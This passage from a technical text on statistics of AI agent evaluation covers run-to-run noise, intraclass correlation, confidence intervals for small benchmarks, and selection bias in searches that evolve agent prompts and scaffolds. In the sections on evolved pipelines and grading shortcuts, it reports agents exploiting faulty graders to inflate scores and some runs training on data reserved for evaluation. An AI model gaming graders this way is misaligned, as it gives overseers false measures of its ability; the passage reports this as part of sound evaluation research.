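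Pairing cannot remove the randomness of the trials themselves, because chance affects A's and B's results on an item independently. If each agent has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 112 items, almost as many as the 120 on which A and B disagree. Trial noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.1 points, which is nearly all of the total standard error of 2.2. Ten runs of each agent would reduce the total to about 0.8 points, and a 4-point gap that persisted would then be beyond reasonable doubt.

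For the same reason, pairing does not lower the numbers of runs in the earlier table. Those numbers are for a fixed set of items, so differences in difficulty between items add no error for pairing to remove.

Miller gives a planning formula that covers both sources of error. The number of items needed to detect a difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two within-item variances, K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per item, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' true success rates. The more the models agree on which items are hard, the smaller ω² is.

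Suppose both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes the following numbers of items.

| Trials per item for each model | Both models on the same items | Each model on its own items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 4,361 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 1,745 |
| Unlimited | 727 | 1,454 |

Pairing reduces the number of items needed by 727 in every row, which is 17% of the total with one trial per item and half once repeats have removed the trial noise. (Miller gives 969 items for the paired case with unlimited trials because he uses 1/9 for ω², but his inputs give 1/12.) SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, too few for any row of this table. Two versions of the same agent would usually have a correlation above 0.5 and so need fewer items.

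### How consistent agents are on GAIA and FRAMES

How much repeats can help depends on the split between the two variances, which the intraclass correlation measures. Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation on GAIA, with 64 trials per question. GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty and require an assistant to reason, search and use tools. The results below are for two models with web search.

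| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o: score and ICC | GPT-5: score and ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7%, 0.56 | 62.3%, 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2%, 0.66 | 54.2%, 0.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6%, 0.30 | 44.2%, 0.63 |

On FRAMES, where a system has to combine facts from several documents, eight configurations had ICCs between 0.50 and 0.74 on a random 50 of the 824 questions. If a score is meant to describe a wider population of questions, unlimited repeats would make its standard error only 12% smaller than that of a single run at an ICC of 0.77, and 45% smaller at an ICC of 0.30.

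Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that developers replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but their own figures don't support this rule. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search 63.5%, though GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). With 64 trials per question, the standard error of that 14-point gap from trial noise is only 0.7 points, so GPT-5 is clearly better on these 50 questions. The 50 questions may not represent the other 774, but a higher ICC would not reduce that uncertainty.

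A model can have a low ICC even when its scores vary little from run to run. GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 on GAIA's third level is the lowest in the table, but a single run of those 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o fails almost all of the questions almost every time, so there is little variance either between questions or between runs of the same question. GPT-5's lead of 38 points would be obvious from one run of each model.

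### Fifty-two identical runs on one task

A team that wants an agent for its own work may have one task to test it on instead of a benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied such a case. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The testers scored each agent's program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715.

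One study paired three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same settings. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger, at 0.0107. Runs varied because the agents wrote better programs on some attempts than on others. Measurement error contributed little, because a million flights determine a finished program's score to within about 0.0005.

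Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of agents running on the same model, using the average of three runs for each agent. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By the power formula, telling the most different agents apart would take 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with another. They note that these numbers are underestimates, because they chose the widest gaps after seeing the data.

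The design could detect larger effects. Replacing one model with a bigger one from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, about seven standard errors with roughly 150 runs of each. If each model had been run only once, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time. According to the formula, a gap this size requires 21 runs of each model.

A team that only wants a good program needs far fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the bigger model did. This required checking for rule-breaking first, because ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had broken the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation.

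Fifty-two runs on one task have the same limitation as many runs on one benchmark. On flights from the following year, the programs kept a third of their gain over the starting program. The bigger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations, so detecting it would take about 80 runs of each model instead of 21.

### Small variation and close rankings

An agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary between runs. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In five runs of 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averaged 90.8%, with a deviation of 1.8 points, which is less than one task.

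Even when scores vary little from run to run, it takes many runs to tell two competitors apart if the gap between them is just as small. The best configurations scored 91.6% on the same tasks. If their runs vary by the same small amount, confirming a true gap of 0.8 points would take about 80 runs of each.

In the MM-ToolSandBox tests described earlier, Ma and colleagues also found small deviations, and repeated runs never changed the order of the two agents. But three repetitions are weak evidence that the order is stable, and in one of the three regradings of recorded trials, the agents were almost exactly tied.

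The order of a whole leaderboard is more likely to change between runs than the order of one pair, because eight models form 28 pairs and any of them can switch. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompt styles. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings had at least one pair in a different order from the combined result of all three runs. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

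They also report that going from one run to three lowered the standard error by only 5%. If trial noise were the only source of error, it would have fallen by 42%. The obvious reason is the choice of problems, which adds error that repeats don't reduce. That error affects a ranking less because all the models attempt the same problems, so repeats can make the order more stable while hardly narrowing the interval around each score.

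The second run probably helps less than 83% suggests, because the combined result used as the standard already included both runs. The reversals also involved close competitors. Every comparison that was statistically significant after one run remained significant after three.

### How many tasks preserve a decision

Testers can also save money by leaving out tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that represent a whole benchmark. They described each task by how well every agent had done on it, and a program swapped tasks in and out until the mix of results in the subset resembled the mix in the full set. To check a subset, they built it without one agent's results and compared that agent's score on the subset with its full score. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between the two sets of scores. Meeting that threshold took 50 of 295 tasks for OSWorld,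 26 of 143 for CUA-World and 52 of 63 for OSWorld 2.0.

A rank correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach when the agents differ widely, and it allows neighbours to change places. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, set a stricter test. He took the recorded results of complete runs, revealed them task by task in random order, and checked whether a partial run would lead to the same choice between two agents as the complete one. A share of tasks counted as sufficient if it met three conditions:

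- the partial run gave the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases, counted separately for each direction of error;
- the partial run reached a conclusion too early, before covering all groups of tasks in proportion, in at most 5% of all cases;
- at most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

The smallest sufficient shares, when any lead at all counted as a win, were as follows.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Share of tasks needed |
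|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | operate everyday apps by writing code | 15% |
| tau-bench | use tools while talking to a simulated user | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | repair software | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, partial runs seldom led to a wrong choice, but they left too many close pairs undecided. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points instead of any lead, smaller shares of the full run were enough. The savings therefore depend on how close the competitors are and on the smallest lead that matters to the user.

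This method treats the complete run as correct, although it usually contains one trial per item. If two equally good agents finish 2 points apart by luck, the method counts a partial run that reproduces the gap as a success. A tester comparing closely matched agents may need to run every task several times.

### When repeats vary more than they should

The standard formulas assume that a system has a fixed chance of success on each item and that its trials are independent. The number of successes on an item then follows a binomial distribution. With a 50% chance of success and ten trials, the system succeeds four to six times in 66% of cases, and all ten trials have the same result in 0.2% of cases.

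Now suppose the chance of success varies between batches of ten trials, perhaps because a website is slow on some days, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average is still 50%, but every count of successes from zero to ten is now equally likely, so all ten trials agree 18% of the time. Variation beyond what the binomial distribution predicts is called overdispersion. The beta-binomial distribution allows for it by drawing each batch's chance of success from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. It has one more parameter than the binomial, which controls how widely the chance varies.

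Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found strong overdispersion on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Their Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, fit much better when they replaced the binomial distribution with the beta-binomial. The change hardly affected the ranking of the agents, but it showed that standard methods greatly underestimate the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench*, which tests whether AI systems can find known security flaws in software, reports a similar improvement in fit from the same change.

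Overdispersion of this kind can occur even when trials don't influence one another. If an agent is unusually good at one task, it will succeed at that task more often than its general ability predicts, and this will appear as extra variation in a Rasch model. Repeats of that task then provide less information about general ability than you would expect from their number.

Ignoring the correlation can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares error rates estimated from language models' repeated judgments with human labels. On one benchmark, the binomial model's intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's. The binomial model also underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 points. The beta-binomial model did better, but on a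 harder benchmark its intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in only 57% of settings.

One setting in the SWE-bench experiment might also be overdispersed. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero averaged 22.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If trials were independent, the standard deviation at that average could be at most 1.9 points, and only if all 500 items were equally hard, which they are not. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the deviation, so the high value may be chance. A busy server could also cause it by lowering the agent's success on many items in the same run. Testers can guard against such shifts by alternating runs of the two agents instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

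### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items are often too small for this approximation.

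The failure is easiest to see when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20), which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian interval initially assumes that all success rates are equally likely. After s successes in n questions, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

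| Correct out of 20 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

In a simulation of 80,000 small benchmarks with known success rates and 3 to 100 questions each, 95% intervals based on a normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

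The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In further tests with other distributions, the method still generally did at least as well as the normal interval. The Wilson interval makes no assumption about how the true rates are distributed.

Comparing two models on the same few questions has this problem too. None of the non-Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried was reliable for these comparisons. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between the two models' answers. The Bayesian model also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which testers often want to know.

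Repeating the questions doesn't make a small benchmark large enough for the normal-approximation formula, and pooling the repeats would also make a Wilson interval too narrow. In simulations where questions came in groups, as repeated trials of one item do, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage at every size.

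## What happens when the highest noisy score is kept

A search over prompts, programs or agent designs compares many candidates and usually returns the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, even if no single test is biased, because a lucky error helps a candidate win. This excess is called selection bias. In several recent searches for better agents, the bias was larger than the real improvement.

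### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose a search tests K candidates once each, and all of them have the same true score. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner is then simply the candidate with the luckiest test. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, all K errors are below xσ with probability Φ(x)^K. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average is κσ, with

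κ = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, uses the same integral to find the average gap between the best and worst of K normal numbers. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the best lies half of that gap above the mean. The last column of the table assumes a noise of 4.5 points.

| Equal candidates | κ | Winner's score too high by |
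|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.3 points |

If someone entered the same prompt a hundred times under different names, the highest-scoring copy would appear 11 points better than it is.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for managers who choose projects by their estimated value. The chosen project disappoints on average, even though none of the estimates is biased. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three equal options. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. A clearly better option wins even without a lucky error, so its selection is weaker evidence that its value was overestimated.

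The bias arises because the same score is used both to choose the winner and to report its quality. A fresh test of the winner avoids this bias because its result did not affect the choice.

### How far to shrink the winner's score

Candidates normally differ in quality. Let their true scores have standard deviation s, and suppose the search tests each candidate m times and averages the results. The measured scores then have variance s² + σ²/m, and only s² comes from real differences. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is

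average of all candidates + h × (its score − that average), with h = s²/(s² + σ²/m)

When each candidate is tested once, h is the intraclass correlation, calculated over candidates instead of items. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5, h is 4/(4 + 20.25), or 0.16. A candidate that scores 12 points above average is then probably only about 2 points better than average.

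The formula does not include the number of candidates. With more candidates, the highest score is more extreme, so multiplying its larger excess by the same h already removes more points.

Shrinking can change the order of the candidates only when some have had more tests than others. Suppose one prompt scored 8 points above the average in a single test, and another averaged 4 points above it in ten tests. With the same spread and noise as before, the first prompt's expected advantage is 1.3 points and the second's is 2.7. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates this way before choosing a candidate.

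Animal breeders have long used the same rule, called the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, the next generation beats the herd's old average by only a fraction of what the parents did, because part of the parents' lead was not hereditary. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied this equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. Hu and Tang picked the version that scored best on a small set of test items, then measured its lead over the round's average on other items. When they used 16 items to pick the best version, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead was real, depending on the model and task.

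The formula predicted these shares with an average error of 6 percentage points. Its predictions were too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous. Such rewrites increase the spread s and are easy to reject, but rejecting them does little to identify the best of the remaining candidates.

### More candidates or more repeats in one round

Suppose a search can afford 100 tests, where each test is one run of a candidate over a benchmark. Producing a new candidate costs nothing. The winner's measured excess over the average is κ√(s² + σ²/m), and multiplying it by h gives the expected true gain:

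true gain = κs²/√(s² + σ²/m)

With a true spread of 2 points and a noise of 4.5, the possible plans compare as follows.

| Candidates × tests of each | Winner's measured excess | Share that is real | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 12.4 points | 16% | 2.0 points |
| 50 × 2 | 8.5 points | 28% | 2.4 points |
| 20 × 5 | 5.3 points | 50% | 2.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 3.8 points | 66% | 2.5 points |
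| 5 × 20 | 2.6 points | 80% | 2.1 points |

The plan whose winner has the highest measured score gives the smallest true gain. Testing 20 candidates five times each gives the largest true gain, although testing anywhere from 10 to 50 candidates does nearly as well.

Repeats help more here than in estimating a group's average, where the errors of different candidates cancelled. When the search keeps one winner, other candidates' errors can't offset that winner's error. The returns from adding candidates also diminish quickly. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises κ by 34% but lowers the correlation between measured and true scores from 0.70 to 0.41.

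Without noise, testing 100 candidates once each would be best. The best number of candidates falls as the noise grows, but not below five, because under very strong noise the true gain is proportional to κ/√K, which is largest at five candidates. The calculation also assumes that true scores are normally distributed. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, a wider search is more valuable, because it is more likely to include one of them and even a noisy test will probably identify it.

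These plans give every candidate the same number of tests. A search can do better by dropping weak candidates early and using the remaining tests on the others.

### A thousand searches for better agents

The noise of 4.5 points is the highest that Zeng and colleagues measured in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a large study of agent evolution. Agent evolution methods change an agent's text or code but not its model's weights. A language model proposes each change, and most of the methods keep it if the agent then scores higher.

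Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks. GEPA evolves prompts, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill evolve written guides called skills, and ReasoningBank collects notes from earlier tasks. HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE change the scaffold around the model. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated world), SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet edits) and OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents).

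They ran most combinations of method, model and benchmark eight times from the start and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. This took 1,030 complete searches and more than 2.1 million test trajectories. With this design they could split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of one reported score = σ² + τ²

The evaluation noise, σ², measures how much repeated tests of one finished agent differ. The run-to-run variance, τ², measures how much the true quality of the finished agents differs between searches by the same method. Only σ² affects a comparison of two finished agents, but both affect a comparison of two methods, because a new search produces a different agent.

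The standard deviation σ ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, while the standard deviation τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. In nine papers on agent evolution, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. The power formula, with τ² + σ² as the variance, gives the number of searches per method needed to detect a lead of that size. The last column shows how often running one search per method and testing it once identified the best of the four methods that evolve text.

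| Benchmark | Searches needed, each result tested once | Searches needed, each result tested many times | Best method identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

Running one search per method on Terminal-Bench identifies the best of four methods only slightly more often than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time.

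Most of the variance on Terminal-Bench was evaluation noise, so about eight searches with four tests of each finished agent would be as informative as 23 searches with one test of each. On ALFWorld, repeated tests alone help less, because different searches produce agents of different quality.

### Helpful candidates and selection near chance

A search can fail because it never proposes a better candidate or because it proposes one but doesn't select it. Zeng and colleagues argue that selection is the bottleneck. To see whether good proposals exist, they had a model write 100 skills after studying ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks.

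The best skill solved 57.5% of its 160 trials, compared with 49.2% for the average skill and 41.9% for the worst. Selection bias could produce almost the same lead, though Zeng and colleagues present the result as evidence that some skills help across tasks. If tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the standard error for each skill would be √(1/6 ÷ 160), or 3.2 points. The best of 100 equally good skills would then be expected to score 8.1 points above the average, and the observed lead was 8.3.

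Their other comparison does allow for luck. They estimated how well an agent would do if it had the best of the 100 skills for each task, then repeated the calculation with simulated skills that were all equally good. The real skills reached 61.8% and the simulated ones 58.4%. This 3.4-point difference depends on how similar the statistical model allows the skills to be, and other settings gave differences between 2.2 and 6.4 points, the smallest of which was within the uncertainty. Helpful skills therefore probably exist, but the evidence is stronger for skills that help with particular tasks than for one that helps with every task.

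For the selection step, Zeng and colleagues used another 100 skills and 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selector was given one trial of each of two skills on a task and had to pick the better one. They judged its choices by the remaining 7 to 14 trials.

| Selector | Picks the better skill |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail in one trial | 49.7% |
| Selection rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, two trials | 48.6% |
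| Language models that read the whole trajectory | 45.4% to 49.0% |

Accuracy near 50% is about what one would expect from so little evidence. If a selector compares one pass or fail result for each of two skills and breaks ties at random, it chooses the better skill with probability 50% plus half the gap between their success rates. A gap of 6 points gives 53%.

Two features of the test also pull the figures towards 50%. The reference is based on the few remaining trials, so it often ranks the wrong skill higher. The test also chooses using one trial of one task, whereas a real search usually adds up results from many tasks first. The figures show that a single trial is nearly useless for choosing between similar skills, but a whole search could still do better than chance.

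### Recorded gains that disappeared

Whole searches did little better in practice. Zeng and colleagues went back to searches by SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, eight for each method with each of two models. Each search had tried every version of the agent once on each of 18 validation tasks, which it used to choose between candidates. Zeng and colleagues retested all the versions on the same tasks, aiming for eight trials per task.

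The searches had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. Retesting on the same tasks showed changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points, so the difference came from lucky trials and not from an easy set of tasks.

Luck alone would produce gains of this size. SkillOpt-Lite tried three edits on Terminal-Bench and kept an edit only if it raised the validation score. Noise of 4 points on the 53 test tasks corresponds to about 7 points on 18 similar tasks. If none of the edits made a difference, the final recorded score would be the highest of four scores from equally good candidates, the starting version and the three edits. On average, that score would be 1.03 × 7, or about 7 points, above the starting score.

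Wrong choices also made the searches diverge. All of them began with the same agent, so τ started at zero. By the last round it had reached 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. Two searches using the same method could therefore end as far apart as two competing methods in a typical paper.

More repeats helped when Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite for up to eight rounds in 16 independent searches, averaging 16 validation trials per task instead of using one. The mean test score of the final agents rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single trials, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. The (1+1) algorithm can get stuck on a lucky stored score in the same way.

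The comparison did not use equal budgets, because 16 trials per candidate take 16 times as many evaluations as one trial. It shows that less noise leads to better agents, but not that repeating each evaluation 16 times is better than using the same total number of evaluations to test more candidates four times each.

The evidence about individual candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench, the noisiest of the four benchmarks, and the retested searches used only two methods. Selection should work better on a benchmark with less noise or larger differences between candidates.

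### Large gains from grading shortcuts

Some searches recorded gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large for noise to explain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks and found that most came from shortcuts in the grading. When they repaired the graders and scored the same agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The following results are for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study.

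| Benchmark | What the search exploited | Gain before repair | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | the grader accepts only a bare whole number | 55.3 | 1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | the grader reads every formula as an empty cell | 31.1 | 6.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | one answer option is correct whenever it appears | 27.1 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | the grader rejects correct answers in other words | 23.3 | 5.8 |

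One answer option in LiveMathematicianBench is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. It appears in 85 of the 177 questions and is the right choice in all 85, so a model can answer those questions without reading the mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues also tested adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions, such as a rule to write values instead of spreadsheet formulas. In cases where the reported gain was above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of it. They chose each sentence after reading the evolved instructions, so the test shows that one rule is enough to produce most of the gain, but the search may also have found other useful changes.

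Noisy selection favours shortcuts because they change the result on many tasks at once. Under SpreadsheetBench's original grader, writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. Under the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points because the repair software could not calculate some functions. That gain amounts to only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and only 2 of 12 new agents kept the habit. Because the original grader marks the formulas wrong every time, more repeats would have made the shortcut easier to find and the inflated gain look more certain.

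Some large gains were real. Two scaffold methods improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld, where Zeng and colleagues found no fault in the grading. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that setting alone added 29 points in one search. GEPA's remaining gain on HotpotQA came from finding more of the relevant articles. These improvements were also large enough to detect easily.

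### Luck with the items

A candidate may also win because it happens to suit the items in the validation set, and repeating trials does not remove this kind of luck. Hu and Tang measured it by scoring candidates on 600 held-out items, which the search never used. In 20-round loops that used the same 16 validation items throughout, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items. With 256 validation items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

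Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, its recorded and real gains were as follows.

| Benchmark | Task | Recorded gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | classify questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | classify bank customers' requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | solve school mathematics problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

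With 256 items, the recorded and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set did not help GEPA find better programs, because each candidate used more of the budget, and the extra candidates tried with the small set made up for its less accurate scores. After 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 programs with the small set, with a held-out gain on TREC of 18.5 points, and 9 programs with the large set, with a gain of 19.0 points.

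MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, chooses from a set of instructions that it writes at the start, so a small validation set lets it test few extra candidates. With MIPROv2, the larger validation set was clearly better on TREC, with a held-out gain of 11.4 points against 5.8 for the smaller set.

A validation set can therefore be large enough to find a better prompt but much too small to measure how good that prompt is. Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that the search never uses. In their loops with 16 validation items, this took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred unused items.

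Acceptance tests address a different part of the problem. The test in *PACE* (2026), for example, limits how often a search replaces its current version with one that is no better.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ask whether a reported score should describe the one prompt that happened to win or the performance to expect from running the whole search again and using whatever it returns. Their method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates from a finished search and a new pool of items. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. Within each split, the items that raise a candidate's weight therefore cannot also raise its score.

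The weights in their main experiments were nearly equal, though. A candidate with 65% accuracy received only about 5% more weight than one with 60%. The result is close to the shortlist's average score, which may be well below the score of the prompt a company would deploy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these two scores can differ.

### Retesting evolved pipelines

Both kinds of luck appear in *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026), a study of small models that write code. McAndrews used an evolutionary algorithm to design pipelines in which one model writes a program, a computer runs it, and a second model repairs the errors. The search tested each pipeline once per generation, on 25 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. McAndrews then ran the best pipelines on all 164 problems, once at first and later five times.

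| System | Problems solved in one run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 82 | 76.6 |
| One model that repairs its own programs | 99 | 94.0 |
| Two models, designed by hand | 101 | 93.6 |
| Best evolved pipeline | 106 | 98.2 |

The scores fell by 5% to 7%, or 3 to 5 percentage points. McAndrews concludes that testing candidates only once selects lucky pipelines over good ones. The table is weak evidence for this, because the single model fell by nearly as much as the evolved pipeline, even though no search had selected it. The score from a single run should be too low as often as it is too high, unless the run was picked for its high score. Chance or a change in the testing conditions may explain why all four scores fell.

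The scores from the search are stronger evidence. The best evolved pipeline solved 21 of its 25 problems during the search, or 84%, but averaged 60% on the full benchmark. If its true success rate was 60%, its score on 25 random problems would have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the search score was about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The best of 100 equally good candidates would be expected to score about that far above its true rate. With 20 pipelines per generation, a search produces 100 scores in five generations, although scores within a generation are not fully independent because the pipelines are tested on the same problems.

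Another search had a higher best score, 22 out of 25, but its pipeline solved fewer problems in the five full runs, averaging 93.8. McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate during the search. Using more than 25 problems would help too.

### Programs with deterministic scores

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether noise also limits searches that evolve a program to solve a task directly. Ordinary code can return the same result every time, and they note that these searches have made steady progress on fast routines for graphics processors, abstract puzzles and Atari games. They also did not study methods that retrain the model.

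If a score is deterministic, σ is zero and h is 1. The candidate with the highest score is then the best on the listed items, and repeating the evaluation adds no information. The recorded gain is real for a program that only has to solve those items, but if the program has to work on new inputs, its lead may still depend on which items are in the test set. Only testing on new items will show how much of that lead is real.

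## Spending repeats where a decision is still in doubt

A few tests can show that a candidate is hopeless, but telling the best two apart may take hundreds. Several procedures therefore use the results so far to decide which candidate to test next. They can pick the winner as reliably as testing every candidate equally often, with far fewer tests. But checking the results more often creates more chances to be misled by noise, which a procedure has to allow for.

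### The cost of one comparison

Under the power formula, telling apart two candidates whose true scores differ by Δ takes about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² tests of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

*Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) derives the same scaling for drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules, a noisy test scores them, and developers retrain the model on the best ones. Confirming that a new molecule is a real improvement multiplies the number of tests by a factor proportional to σ²/Δ². This factor comes from best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best-paying of several slot machines by playing them. When extreme errors are common, the paper replaces the plain average with estimates that those errors affect less, such as the median of several group averages.

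Suppose the engineer has eight gaits, A to H, with true speeds of 15, 14, 12, 11, 9, 8, 6 and 5 centimetres per second, and wants to find the fastest. The timing error has a standard deviation of 2, as before. Separating A from B takes 63 timings of each, separating A from C takes 7 of each, and separating A from H takes one of each. Timing all eight gaits 63 times would take 504 timings. Timing A and B 63 times each, and every other gait only as often as its gap from A requires, would take 143. The engineer doesn't know the gaps beforehand, so has to estimate them from the early timings.

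### Racing

In a race, all candidates start together and the tester drops any candidate as soon as the evidence against it is clear. For the eight gaits, the engineer repeats these steps.

1. Time every remaining gait once more.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the true speed of each.
3. Drop any gait whose upper limit is below another gait's lower limit.
4. Stop when one gait is left or when the remaining gaits have had 50 timings each, and choose the one with the highest average.

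The intervals have to be wider than usual because there are many of them. Eight gaits with up to 50 timings each give up to 400 intervals. To be 95% sure that none of them misses the true speed, the engineer allows each a 0.05/400 chance of missing. With normally distributed errors, each interval then extends 3.84 standard errors in either direction instead of 1.96.

If the averages stay close to the true speeds, G and H drop out after 3 timings, F after 5, E after 7, D after 15 and C after 27. The intervals for A and B still overlap after 50. The race takes 160 timings, compared with 400 if every gait got 50.

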